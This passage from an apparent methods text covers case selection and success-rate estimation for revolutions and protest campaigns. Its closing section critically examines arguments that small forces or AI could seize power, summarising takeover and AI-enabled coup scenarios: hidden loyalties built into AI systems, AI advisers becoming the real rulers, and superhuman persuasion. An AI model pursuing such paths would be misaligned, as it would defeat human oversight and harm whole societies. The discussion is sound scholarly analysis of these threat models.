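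The rule of exclusion removes none of the ten cases. Foreign intervention may have made communist success less likely, but it did not make it impossible, since foreign armies also intervened in Russia and the Bolsheviks survived. Intervention is therefore not grounds for excluding Finland, where German troops helped to defeat the Reds, or Hungary, where the Romanian army ended communist rule.

The possibility principle excludes more cases if the population is all European countries, including those where nobody made a bid for power. Albania in 1920 passes the rule of inclusion because its state had barely recovered from wartime collapse and had little army. But it had no communist party until 1941, so there was nobody to take power and the rule of exclusion removes it. Italy in 1920 stays in because workers had occupied factories across the north and the socialists had a huge following, although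 the unions voted against turning the occupations into a revolution. Italy is a negative case for a theory of why communists took power in some countries and not others, but not for a theory of why some bids succeeded, because there was no bid.

### What 133 days does to the count

Whether the Hungarian case counts as a success depends on how long a party has to hold power to have "gained" it. In March 1919 the government in Budapest resigned after the Allies demanded that it give up more territory. The Social Democrats then merged with the communists, whose leader, Béla Kun, was in prison at the time. The new government lasted from 21 March to 1 August.

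| Minimum time in power | Successes among the eight relevant bids | With a noted persuader | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4 (Russia, Hungary, Finland, Bavaria) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| 30 days | 3 (Russia, Hungary, Finland) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 100 days | 2 (Russia, Hungary) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| One year | 1 (Russia) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold for success from a year in power to 100 days doubles the number of successes and makes persuasion look much more useful. Hungary and Russia both had all three factors, and both succeeded by the 100-day threshold, which fits the theory. But Hungary failed by the one-year threshold, so the three factors together can't be sufficient for lasting power. A researcher using that threshold would then look for other differences, such as the size of the country, the strength of the invading armies or the treatment of the peasants. A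 threshold of 100 days may be long enough for an argument about whether persuaders can seize a state, but a year is if anything too short for one about whether they can keep it.

None of these differences is strong statistical evidence. If persuasion made no difference and two successes fell at random among the eight bids, both would fall among the three bids with noted persuaders about 11% of the time. A single success would fall among those three 37.5% of the time. The result would be weaker still if Kun were counted as a leader of the German rising of March 1921, which is disputed. The Communist International, the Moscow-based association of communist parties, had sent him to Germany, where he pressed the party to act. Counting him would mean that noted persuaders led four bids and won two, and both successes would fall among those four by chance about 21% of the time.

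The state of the army predicted the outcome much better. All four bids that began where the government had no army able and willing to defend it took a capital, and the four that began where it had one failed. Chance would produce this split once in 70 times. But the coding of Berlin is doubtful, because the government had few reliable soldiers in the city when the rising began and gathered more over the following days. If Berlin is counted as a case without such an army, four of five bids succeeded where the government lacked one, and none of three where it had one. Chance would produce that result about 7% of the time. A historian who knows that a government survived may also be inclined to describe its army as loyal.

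Hindsight affects the leadership column too. Georgi Dimitrov, one of the leaders in Bulgaria, became world famous for his defence speeches at the 1933 Reichstag fire trial. A biographer could easily assume he was already that persuasive in 1923 and code him as a noted persuader, which would add another failed persuader to the table. In Russia, Trotsky's reputation as an orator in 1917 is a safer basis for the code than later portraits of Lenin.

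The bids also failed in different ways. Ragin suggests asking "What happened instead?" about each negative case, because "no revolution" can cover many outcomes. In Hungary the Romanian army drove out a government that had already taken power, in Bulgaria the national army put down a rising, and in Germany the leadership backed out in October 1923. Better persuasion might have helped in Germany, where a conference of workers' delegates had just refused to support a general strike. It is less clear how it would have helped in Hungary.

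### The rules need a theory first

Under the possibility principle, researchers choose cases using the same explanatory factors that the cases are supposed to test. Vienna and Estonia are excluded only because the theory above has three factors. If it also included surprise or foreign help, Estonia would qualify, since the rising there relied on both. A researcher with a different theory would get a different list of failures.

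This dependence protects a bad theory less than it might seem to. The rule of inclusion removes only failures in which every factor was unfavourable, and the theory would have predicted those anyway. Each remaining failure had at least one favourable factor, so the rule tends to keep the cases that are hard for the theory to explain. If the theory includes a factor that doesn't matter, the rule will bring in failures that had that factor, and these help to expose the mistake.

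But the rule can also bias a test against a theory, and it fails when the theory has only one factor. In the invented population of 1,000 movements, only 98 of the 980 failures had a gifted persuader. If the gift is the only factor in the theory, the rule of inclusion discards the other 882 failures. That leaves a success rate of about 15.5% with the gift and 100% without it, because the only ungifted movements left are the two that succeeded. The gift then looks like a handicap, although it was a great advantage in the full population.

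So someone who wants to know whether a factor raises the chance of success should judge possibility from other factors, including those in rival theories. But this can remove informative cases. If leadership no longer counts towards inclusion in the communist example, Berlin drops out, because its noted persuaders were the only factor in its favour. The success rate at 100 days for cases with noted persuaders then becomes two out of two, because the rule has removed the one that failed. With so few cases, it is better to keep Berlin and report the results with and without it.

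### Possibility is a matter of degree

Most historians would call revolution in a stable, prosperous country extremely unlikely rather than impossible, so a researcher has to decide how unlikely a case can be before it stops counting. *Appendix F* criticizes Mahoney and Goertz on this point. For a factor on a continuous scale, Mahoney and Goertz ask the researcher to choose and justify a cutoff above which the outcome counts as possible, and critics can always dispute that choice. They say that researchers often set the cutoff fairly high, for instance above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but may lower it if it would exclude too many cases.

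*Appendix F* applies the possibility principle to a study of when governments intervene out of economic nationalism or geopolitical rivalry. The study used continuous factors and a theory about probabilities. *Appendix F* first sets the cutoff for each factor at its median and then at its average. Both cutoffs excluded only a negligible number of cases, probably because the study had already limited its population by sector and size.

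The rule of inclusion also excludes fewer cases when a theory has more factors, because a case has to fall below the cutoff on every factor to be excluded. If the factors are unrelated and each cutoff is at the median, the rule excludes about half the cases with one factor, a quarter with two, and 3% with five. A theory with a long list of factors therefore makes nearly every failure relevant. Before relying on the rule, a researcher can check how many cases it removes and whether the conclusion changes when the cutoff moves.

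A theory about probabilities doesn't need a sharp line between possible and impossible, but irrelevant cases can distort a correlation even without one. In the table of 1,000 cases above, the correlation would be almost as misleading if each of the 980 calm cases had a one-in-a-million chance of revolution. If those calm countries differ from the others in known ways, a researcher can instead keep them and compare countries with similar backgrounds. This makes better use of the data than a cutoff, but it needs many more cases than most historians have.

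### Choosing too many near misses

A failure can be close to success in two ways. It may have had many of the right conditions, as Germany did in 1923 with its large communist party, or it may have nearly worked, as in Hungary. The rule of inclusion selects cases only by their conditions. A researcher who instead picks the failures that came closest to succeeding is selecting on the outcome again, and the truncation described earlier will make real causes look weaker. This is easy to do by accident, because historians write more about risings that nearly succeeded than about those the police quickly put down.

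Favouring cases with many of the right conditions also has a drawback. *Appendix F* identifies the cases most likely to have had an intervention and draws four of them at random. This is a good way to find out why an intervention didn't happen where the theory predicted one. But if every failure in a study has the same favourable conditions as the successes, a comparison can't show whether those conditions helped. Among the communist bids, a researcher who compared Russia only with Hungary couldn't tell whether the state of the army mattered, because it was favourable in both. Bulgaria is a more useful comparison for that purpose, because the communists there had a large following but the army was loyal.

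### Failures without a close match

Many methodologists would prefer a failure that resembles a success in every respect but one. Seawright and Gerring, in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, include such "most similar" cases among seven ways to choose cases. Hungary and Austria in 1919 look like a promising pair. Both were new republics from the same defeated empire, with young communist parties and strong Social Democrats, but the Hungarian Social Democrats merged with the communists and the Austrian ones refused to. *Selecting Cases for Comparative Sequential Analysis* discusses combining matched comparison with close study of the order of events, which would help here because the merger came before the communists took power in Budapest.

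But Austria also depended on food from the Allies, who could have cut it off, and Hungary had just received a demand for more of its territory. The pair therefore differs in at least three ways, and real pairs usually differ in several. The rule of inclusion above would also have excluded Vienna from the study unless defeat in war was one of the factors, which is a good reason to add that factor.

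Mikkelsen argues that failures are worth studying even when no success resembles them closely. He writes about research that uses qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions behind an outcome, then traces the process within chosen cases. The standard advice for such research was to study failures only if they contradicted the explanation or nearly matched a success. Mikkelsen would also study failures that fit a separate explanation of why the outcome doesn't occur. His example is a study of which western European governments relied on social pacts (agreements with unions and employers over economic policy) in the 1990s. Italy, which had a pact, had a weak government, an economy that did not meet the European Union's convergence criteria and moderately centralised unions. Sweden, which had no pact, also missed the criteria but did not have moderately centralised unions.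 Mikkelsen chose Sweden because it was typical of the failures, rather than for any close resemblance to Italy.

Mikkelsen gives three reasons to study a case where the outcome was possible but didn't happen. First, it shows how the outcome fails to come about, which need not be the reverse of how it succeeds. Second, processes tend to vary more across different outcomes than within a single one, so studying failures alongside successes can show where a theory's assumptions break down. Third, researchers can check whether the process that supposedly produces success was also present in the failures. The Bulgarian rising can serve as this kind of check, although no successful bid closely resembles it. If a biographer says that the Bolsheviks won because they spent years agitating among workers and building a disciplined party, it matters that the Bulgarian communists had done the same and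 failed. The biographer would have to add whatever was missing in Bulgaria, perhaps soldiers who would not fight. Mikkelsen doesn't claim that every study needs failures, and he accepts that tracing a process in successes alone can be valuable.

### Random draws and the most informative cases

Random sampling avoids the suspicion that an author has picked convenient failures, but it requires a list of cases. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development Considerations for Case Selection* that having such a list is a big assumption for topics such as protests and social movements, which are hard to observe and delimit. A random draw of two from the ten communist bids would also miss Russia 80% of the time. It is better to study all the successes and a random sample of the relevant failures or, with only ten bids, to study every one.

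*Where the Model Frequently Meets the Road* (2022) describes a proposal to replace the various rules for choosing cases with a single rule, which is to pick the cases expected to discriminate most sharply between rival hypotheses. The paper itself argues that different purposes need different cases. For instance, it suggests that cases with extreme values on the main cause are better than badly predicted ones for discovering important confounders. *Case Selection*, a textbook chapter, offers a more formal version of the single rule, in which the researcher writes down a causal model, works out what each case might reveal, and chooses the cases likely to be most informative.

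Suppose two historians disagree about whether communists took capitals because their leaders were gifted or because the army had stopped defending the government. Russia and Hungary can't settle this, because both had gifted leaders and an army that didn't defend the government. Finland, Bavaria and Berlin are more useful. Communists took the capital in Finland and Bavaria without a noted persuader. In Berlin they had noted persuaders but lost to troops who were willing to fight. If these cases are coded correctly, the army explains who took a capital better than leadership does. Three cases with disputed codes are not enough to settle the matter, but these cases, which a biography of Lenin leaves out, are the ones to read about first.

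## Counting attempts and estimating success rates

The ten communist bids for power came from general histories, which seldom mention groups that planned an uprising but never started it. Such a list is good enough for comparing a few cases closely, but not for estimating how often bids succeed, which requires a list of attempts chosen without regard to how they ended. Researchers should choose the attempts using only facts from early in each one, such as what the group wanted and how many people had joined, and should do so before looking up any outcomes.

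### A random sample of American protest groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied what kinds of American protest group got results between 1800 and 1945. He compiled a long list of organisations from the indexes of history books, drew entries at random and kept those that met his definition of a challenging group, whether they had won or lost. A challenging group had to be trying to mobilise people who were not yet organised and to want something from an opponent outside its own membership. He ended up with 53 groups, ranging from a league of cyclists to the pro-Nazi German American Bund.

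Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won *acceptance* if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. It won *new advantages* if those people got at least some of what the group had asked for.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 20 | 5 |
| No acceptance | 6 | 22 |

The success rate is 38% if success requires both, 49% if it requires new advantages, and 58% if either is enough. The group's goal made a larger difference than the definition of success. Only one of the 16 groups that wanted to displace their opponent altogether won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. For bids for power, one in 16 is therefore a better starting estimate than the overall rate. With so few groups, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 30%.

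Gamson drew his sample at random from groups listed in historians' indexes, so it misses groups too obscure for a historian to index. A circle of 30 people who met for one winter had almost no chance of selection. The random draw protects against Gamson's own preferences, but the historians' preferences could still bias the sample.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900

Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), probably the best-known study of success rates in this field, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. To be included, a campaign generally had to have a "maximalist" goal. The *Why Civil Resistance Works Slides* (2016) list three such goals: changing the regime, ending an occupation, and secession. Each campaign appears in the data once, in the year it ended.

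A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its stated goals, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners. Asian American Books (2026), a newsletter, adds that the campaign had to reach its goal within a year of its peak and have a decisive effect on the result. Waging Nonviolence, an online magazine, reports that 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded by this standard.

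These rates depend partly on where one campaign stops and another begins. Chenoweth and Stephan treat the Defiance Campaign against apartheid in the 1950s as a failure and the struggle of the early 1990s as a success. A researcher who counted both as one forty-year movement would record one success and no failures. The same problem affects the count of communist bids, in which Germany appears three times between 1919 and 1923.

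A more serious worry is that failed nonviolent campaigns are missing from the data. Historians record campaigns that bring down a government, whatever their methods, and they usually record failed insurgencies too, because people died and journalists came. A peaceful movement that fails may attract no attention abroad. Dworschak (2023) discusses this problem in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* and cites a check by Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 South American campaigns that he thought the data should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that some cases were indeed missing but that Lehoucq may have used different entry criteria.

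For every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the data, 53 succeeded and 47 failed. Their success rate would fall to the 26% recorded for violent campaigns only if there were about 104 more failures that nobody recorded, which would mean that researchers missed more than two-thirds of all the failures. Chenoweth and Stephan tested an extreme scenario in which they used half of the violent campaigns to represent failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not appear more successful. Missing failures could plausibly lower the 53% a long way, but they would have to be very numerous to explain the whole difference.

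The evidence that nonviolence *caused* the difference is much more fragile. Chenoweth and Stephan used eight regressions to allow for other influences, such as country size and the number of participants. Dworschak reran them and found that in three, nonviolence by itself had no statistically significant effect. The book had marked those results as significant because it tested nonviolence and the number of participants jointly. He then added simulated failures to the fullest regression that was still significant, which covers only 134 of the 323 campaigns because of missing data. One extra nonviolent failure usually made the result insignificant, even at the lenient 10% level. The result was more robust when he left out the number of participants, which is arguably one of the ways nonviolence works, but it was then vulnerable to omitted causes.

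Dworschak does not conclude that violence works better. Any barely significant result is easy to overturn, and his simulations cover only one kind of gap in the data. He quotes another critic, Alexei Anisin, who thinks many successful violent revolutions are also missing. Adding those would narrow the difference further.

The dispute continues. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluded that the book had misreported some results and that the data gave no clear basis for claiming a substantial advantage for nonviolence. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables. Their August 2026 working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, is titled "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

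### Beissinger's revolutionary episodes

The political scientist Mark Beissinger built his own dataset for *The Revolutionary City* (2022) because no comparable global record of revolutions existed. He told Laczó (2022), in *Mark R. Beissinger*, that the field had relied on comparing a few model cases, which made it hard to generalise. His dataset contains 345 revolutionary episodes. He defines a revolution as a siege of a government by large numbers of its own people, who aim to replace the regime and make substantial changes to politics or society. The definition includes sieges that fail, and he counts an episode as successful if the opposition gains power.

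Social revolutions, the kind Skocpol studied, make up less than a quarter of these episodes. Beissinger found that by the early twentieth century, armed risings in capital cities rarely succeeded, as states had acquired more firepower. What he calls urban civic revolutions, which try to fill central squares with as many people as possible, have succeeded far more often than other types. They have made up about two-fifths of all episodes since 1985. But the governments they produce are less stable, and corruption barely changes.

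Beissinger also found many cases in which both the conditions for revolution and events that could have triggered one were present, but no revolution followed. These cases are his main argument that structural conditions make revolution more likely rather than inevitable.

### How the entry rule and the definition of success move the rate

A stricter entry rule usually raises the success rate, because weak attempts fail early. Beissinger compares revolutions to hurricanes. On his figures, one tropical disturbance in eight strengthens into a depression, one depression in ten becomes a tropical storm, and 60% of storms become hurricanes. The chance of becoming a hurricane is therefore 60% for a storm, 6% for a depression and 0.75% for a disturbance. (The middle figure looks too low for the Atlantic, where most depressions do become storms, but the point about where to start counting doesn't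 depend on it.)

A newer database shows the same effect with real uprisings. Ustyuzhanin, Semichev and Korotayev (2025), in *New Opportunities for Analyzing Revolutions*, cover 2000 to 2024 and include any attempt to overthrow a government by non-institutional means that involved at least 1,000 people. They criticise Chenoweth and Stephan's data for favouring long campaigns. As an example of their own data, they list five Arab Spring uprisings with average turnout estimates.

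| Uprising | Participants | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 11,000,000 | Yes |
| Tunisia, 2010 | 300,000 | Yes |
| Bahrain, 2011 | 300,000 | No |
| Djibouti, 2011 | 30,000 | No |
| Jordan, 2011 | 8,000 | No |

With a threshold of 1,000 participants, two of the five succeeded, or 40%. Raising the threshold to 10,000 makes it two of four, or 50%, and raising it to 100,000 makes it two of three, or 67%. At a million, only Egypt remains, and the success rate is 100%. Five cases are too few to show how much turnout matters, but the researcher's choice of threshold alone moves the success rate from 40% to 100%.

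Turnout is also a risky criterion for including cases because it partly depends on the outcome. Many people join only once the government looks likely to fall, so a high threshold for total participants selects for success. A threshold for turnout in the first week would be safer, where the sources allow it.

The success rate depends just as much on how success is defined. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues count an uprising as a full success if the rebels achieved their main goals and overthrew the government, and as a limited success if they won some concessions without overthrowing it. Egypt is a full success by this definition because President Mubarak fell in 2011. But the army removed his elected successor in 2013, so a researcher who required the new order to last three years would count only one of the five, Tunisia, as a success.

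Counting only lasting victories would also affect the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. Killian Clarke, in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, used data on counterrevolutions from 1900 to 2015 and found that more violent revolutions were less likely to be reversed, because they produced governments with strong and loyal armies. The stricter count would therefore exclude a larger share of nonviolent successes than of violent ones.

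Success rates also change over time. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (2022) reports that fewer than 40% of nonviolent mass campaigns since the early twentieth century fully succeeded, compared with 53% for 1900 to 2006. Beissinger also saw a drop in recent years, which he links to governments learning to keep crowds away from key buildings and to repress them more harshly.

Sometimes the overall success rate changes only because the mix of attempts has changed. In Beissinger's data, the armed share of urban episodes fell from three-quarters before 1985 to one-quarter since then. If armed attempts had always succeeded 20% of the time and unarmed ones 60% (these rates are invented), the overall rate would have risen from 30% to 50% even though neither method had become more effective.

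### Failures that left no record

The smallest failures are missing from all these studies. Most would-be movements end when the founder gives up, the money runs out or nobody comes to the second meeting. At that stage newspapers have nothing to report, and members have little reason to keep records. Lowering a study's threshold for inclusion doesn't add these cases if no source covers them.

One remedy is to start from places where a movement might have formed. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes research on communities chosen because somebody had proposed a risky project there, whether or not anyone protested. There was little conflict in these communities, though decades of scholarship would have led researchers to expect plenty. In almost a third of them, people came to welcome the project for the jobs it would bring. A study of protest movements would have missed these communities.

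Another way to estimate the number of attempts is to compare two lists compiled separately. Suppose that police files for one city name 60 radical groups, newspapers name 50, and 20 groups appear in both. The newspapers then name one in three of the groups in the police files. If they also name one in three of all groups, the city had about 150, although the two lists together contain only 90. This estimate is probably too low, because groups that interested the police also tended to interest reporters, so a group missing from one list was more likely to be missing from the other.

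### Countries that did not survive to be counted

Attempts can also go missing because the unit disappears. Waldner and Smith (2020), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, found this problem even in research that covers every country in the world. Many scholars believe in a "resource curse", in which oil wealth keeps autocrats in power. Much of the evidence comes from the small monarchies of the Persian Gulf, which are very rich in oil and very stable.

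Waldner and Smith argue that five of these monarchies (Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman) exist only because Britain wanted their oil. In the 1830s, before oil mattered, British officials let an earlier Saudi state take control of the coast. When Saudi forces attacked Kuwait in 1920, Britain sent warships, aircraft and marines, and it kept the Saudis out for the next three decades. It also settled succession disputes and built up the rulers' police and administration, which made the monarchies durable. Without oil, the five would probably have become Saudi provinces, and no data set would list them as separate countries.

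The resulting error is a form of *collider bias*, which arises when two factors both affect whether a case gets into the data. Waldner and Smith give the example of celebrities. Suppose beauty and talent are unrelated, but either can make a person famous. Among famous people, anyone who isn't beautiful must be talented, so beauty and talent seem to be negatively related. In the Gulf, oil and British policy together determined which states survived. British policy also made the survivors stable, so oil seems to be linked to stability even if it doesn't cause it.

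To correct for this, Waldner and Smith repeated the usual analysis as though Saudi Arabia had annexed all five. When they measured oil by its share of national income, its link with the survival of autocracies almost vanished. When they used income from oil and gas per person, the link shrank by about a third. In their abstract they call the corrected effect negligible, which fits the first result better than the second. The correction also depends on the accuracy of the history behind it. They looked for similar cases elsewhere, such as the oil-rich Angolan province of Cabinda, and found none that clearly fitted.

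Scott Abramson did for Europe what King, Keohane and Verba recommended, by listing every political unit from 1100 to 1790 and following them all. In his data, the typical state became smaller over the period, and small states were more likely to survive. A well-known theory had held that war favoured big states, but it was based mainly on England, France and other large survivors.

Studies of movements can suffer from collider bias too. Suppose a movement lasts long enough to leave records only if it has a persuasive leader or a rich patron. Every recorded movement with an unpersuasive leader will then have a rich patron. If patrons also help movements win, persuasion will look less useful in the records than it was.

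### Correcting a sample with too many successes

Even with a good list of attempts, a historian can't study a thousand movements in depth. A practical design is to study all the successes and a random sample of the failures, then correct for successes being overrepresented.

In the invented population of 1,000 movements, 20 gained power, and 18 of those had a gifted persuader. The number of the 980 failures that had one was unknown. Suppose a researcher draws 40 of the failures at random and finds that 20 had a gifted persuader.

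| | Successes (all 20) | Failures (40 sampled) | Failures (estimate for all 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted persuader | 18 | 20 | 490 |
| No gifted persuader | 2 | 20 | 490 |

In the sample, 18 of the 38 movements with gifted persuaders succeeded, or 47%. This rate is far too high because the researcher included every success but only 40 of the 980 failures. Each sampled failure therefore represents 24.5 failures, so the 20 with gifted persuaders represent 490. The corrected success rate is 18 ÷ (18 + 490), or 3.5%, the same result as Bayes' rule gives. For movements without a gifted persuader, the correction lowers the rate from 9% to 2 ÷ (2 + 490), or 0.4%.

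The *odds ratio* needs no correction. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In the sample, they are 18 to 20 with a gifted persuader and 2 to 20 without one, so the odds are nine times as high with the gift. In the full population, they are 18 to 490 and 2 to 490, which gives the same ratio. Sampling the failures shrinks both failure counts by the same factor, which cancels out when one set of odds is divided by the other.

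A researcher can therefore learn whether the gift helps without knowing how many movements failed, provided that the sampled failures are typical, but needs the total to estimate the chance of success. Suppose there were really 4,900 failures in total, most of which left no trace. If half of them also had gifted persuaders, the odds ratio is still nine, but each sampled failure now represents 122.5 failures, and the success rate with the gift falls to 18 ÷ (18 + 2,450), or 0.7%.

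With only 40 failures studied, the true share of failed movements with gifted persuaders could lie between about 35% and 65%, which puts the success rate between 2.7% and 5%. Not knowing whether there were 980 failures or 4,900 changes the success rate by a factor of five. Estimating the number of attempts may therefore improve the accuracy of the rate more than studying further failures.

Studying more failures would not make the odds ratio much more precise either. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 44, mainly because only two movements succeeded without a gifted persuader. If the researcher studied all 980 failures and half had a gifted persuader, the interval would still run from about 2.1 to 39. In their standard 2001 guide to rare-events data, Gary King and Langche Zeng advised collecting all the events and roughly two to five times as many cases without the event, because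 each additional case without it adds less information.

The correction fails if the sampled failures are not typical. Suppose half of all failed movements had gifted persuaders, but historians were three times as likely to record those movements as the others. A sample of 40 recorded failures would then contain about 30 with gifted persuaders and 10 without. The odds ratio would be 3 instead of 9, and multiplying the failures by 24.5 or any other single number would not correct it. The suspected error in Chenoweth and Stephan's data runs in the opposite direction, because the failures most likely to be missing are nonviolent ones, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it was.

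### The same correction in a regression

Researchers who want to allow for several factors at once usually use logistic regression, which estimates the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds of success. The result consists of an intercept, which is the log odds when every factor is absent, and a coefficient for each factor. King and Zeng showed that a sample with too many successes makes the intercept too high but leaves the coefficients alone, apart from the usual error in small samples. Their correction is

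corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the share of successes in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample.

In the invented example, τ is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02, and ȳ is 20 ÷ 60, or one-third. The first part of the bracket is 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49 and the second is one-half. Their product is 24.5, which is also the weight the researcher gave each failure.

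The estimated intercept is the log odds of success without a gifted persuader, ln(2 ÷ 20), or −2.30. Subtracting ln(24.5), which is 3.20, gives −5.50. The coefficient for the gift is ln(9), or 2.20, so the log odds with the gift are −3.30. The odds are therefore about 0.037, a success rate of 3.5%, as before.

In a simple table like this, weighting always gives the same result as King and Zeng's correction. With several factors the results can differ slightly, and weighting is safer if the researcher doubts the form of the regression. Both methods require τ, which must come from a count of all attempts because the sample can't supply it. A researcher who is unsure of τ should report the rate for both a low and a high estimate of it.

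### When nobody has succeeded

Even if every attempt on a list failed, the chance of success may be above zero. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still reasonably consistent with n failures is the one that makes this probability 5%. This p is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Attempts, all failed | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
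|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

After 30 failures and no successes, a researcher can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 10%. The same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 failures. This rule, which divides three by the number of failures, sets the limit too high for very short lists, where the exact figure is better. For example, none of the five communist bids without a noted persuader held power for 100 days, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%.

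The possibility principle also matters here, because adding 270 attempts that could not have succeeded to 30 that could would lower the upper limit on the success rate from 10% to 1%. The entry rule matters too, since a limit based on mass uprisings doesn't apply to groups of 30 people.

### Attempts that depend on one another

The confidence interval and the rule of three treat attempts as independent, but real attempts influence each other. Beissinger told Laczó that the spread of revolution from one country to another had always been critical. He described how Tunisians filmed protests and repression on their phones in 2010 and 2011, and relatives abroad collected the footage and made it available in Tunisia almost immediately.

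One wave can add many episodes to a count of revolutions. Grinin and Grinin cite an earlier count of 4.10 new episodes a year from 1985 to 2014, or 3.47 without the collapse of communism. Over 30 years, that difference amounts to about 19 episodes. They all followed the weakening of a single power, the Soviet Union, so a researcher who counts them as 19 separate tests will be far too confident about what causes revolutions to succeed.

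Gamson's groups present a similar problem. Jack Goldstone reanalysed them in 1980 and argued that their successes clustered around national crises such as wars and depressions. If a crisis made the government give way to several groups at once, their victories are weaker evidence about the effect of the groups' own methods than the same number of victories in different decades would be.

A rough adjustment is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts in each wave and r measures how alike the outcomes within a wave are, from 0 (no more alike than those of attempts in different waves) to 1 (always the same). Suppose that 30 attempts, all failures, came in three waves of ten. If r is 0, they count as 30 attempts, and the success rate is probably below 10%. If r is 0.5, they count as about 5.5, and the rate could be as high as 42%. If r is 1, they count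 as only three, and the rate could be as high as 63%.

Historians seldom know r, but they can ask whether learning the result of one attempt would change their estimate for another, given everything else they know about the two. The result usually would change it if the same leaders organised both attempts, if one inspired the other, or if the same foreign power decided the outcome of both. In such cases it is safer to treat the whole wave as one attempt, or at least to leave out each wave in turn and see whether the success rate changes much.

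Influence between attempts can also make their outcomes less alike. Governments watched the urban civic revolutions and learned how to defeat them, so the early successes may have made it harder for later attempts to succeed. Weighting the attempts or widening the interval doesn't correct for this, because the chance of success has changed. A researcher who wants a rate for the present has to rely mainly on recent attempts, even if there are few of them.

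## Checking arguments from historical persuaders to AI

Two published arguments about AI and political power use conquerors and coup plotters as examples rather than orators, though both give persuasion a large role. The earlier one, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), appeared on the AI Impacts website and describes three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the Inca empire. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade.

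Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, so a takeover by a small AI system is less implausible than people sometimes think. He pictured people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

The later argument is from Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, developers might build systems with hidden loyalties, or a few people might have sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, hacking and persuasion.

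The reasoning that arguments of this type share goes roughly as follows:

1. Small groups have gained control of large states.
2. Persuasion and alliance-building decided those cases.
3. AI systems will match or exceed the skill of the people who did it.
4. So an AI system, or someone using one, could gain power in the same way.

Neither work states the argument in quite this form. Forethought relies least on the claim about persuasion, because its main concern is that a plotter with AI would no longer need to win people over. The claim about AI skill has to be tested mainly by experiment, but readers can check the claims about past cases as they would any other historical claims.

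### What the three conquests can prove

In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he was arguing against a simple model of takeover. In that model, an AI system that starts in a laboratory with few resources would need godlike intelligence or technology, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The model treats an overwhelming advantage as necessary, so a single success without one refutes it.

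But a counterexample has to fit Kokotajlo's whole claim, which is about a force that conquers a large region quickly with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies'. The table follows his account of the three cases.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | An empire | An empire | Strategic ports |
| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the enemy | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the enemy | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon |
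| Epidemic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal conflict | Revolt of subject peoples | Civil war | Local rivalries, but no civil war |
| Local allies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires, but they did so during epidemics and with weapons their enemies had never faced. Albuquerque had neither advantage, and he took only ports. In none of the three cases did a small force with a slight advantage bring down an empire in ordinary times.

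How much this matters depends on how large the Spanish advantage in weapons was. At the talk, the interviewer Daniel Filan suggested that armour the Aztecs could not pierce might count as a godlike power. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. That is good reason to think Cortés was far from invincible. The simple model is wrong if it requires a force that could defeat everyone at once, but the cases don't show that a slight advantage is enough.

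The word "quickly" also needs qualification. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor quickly, but his successors were still putting down rebellions a generation later. By Kokotajlo's own dates, the Spanish did not fully control the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### The reply to the charge of cherry-picking

Kokotajlo expected critics to say that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region and period, followed by dozens of lesser ones, could hardly be a coincidence. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that they were just lucky, but it doesn't account for how many expeditions each region sent. If Spain and Portugal had sent 60 expeditions, each with a 5% chance of a great conquest (both numbers are invented), we would expect three great conquests. A region that sent no expeditions would have no conquests, even if its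 soldiers were just as good.

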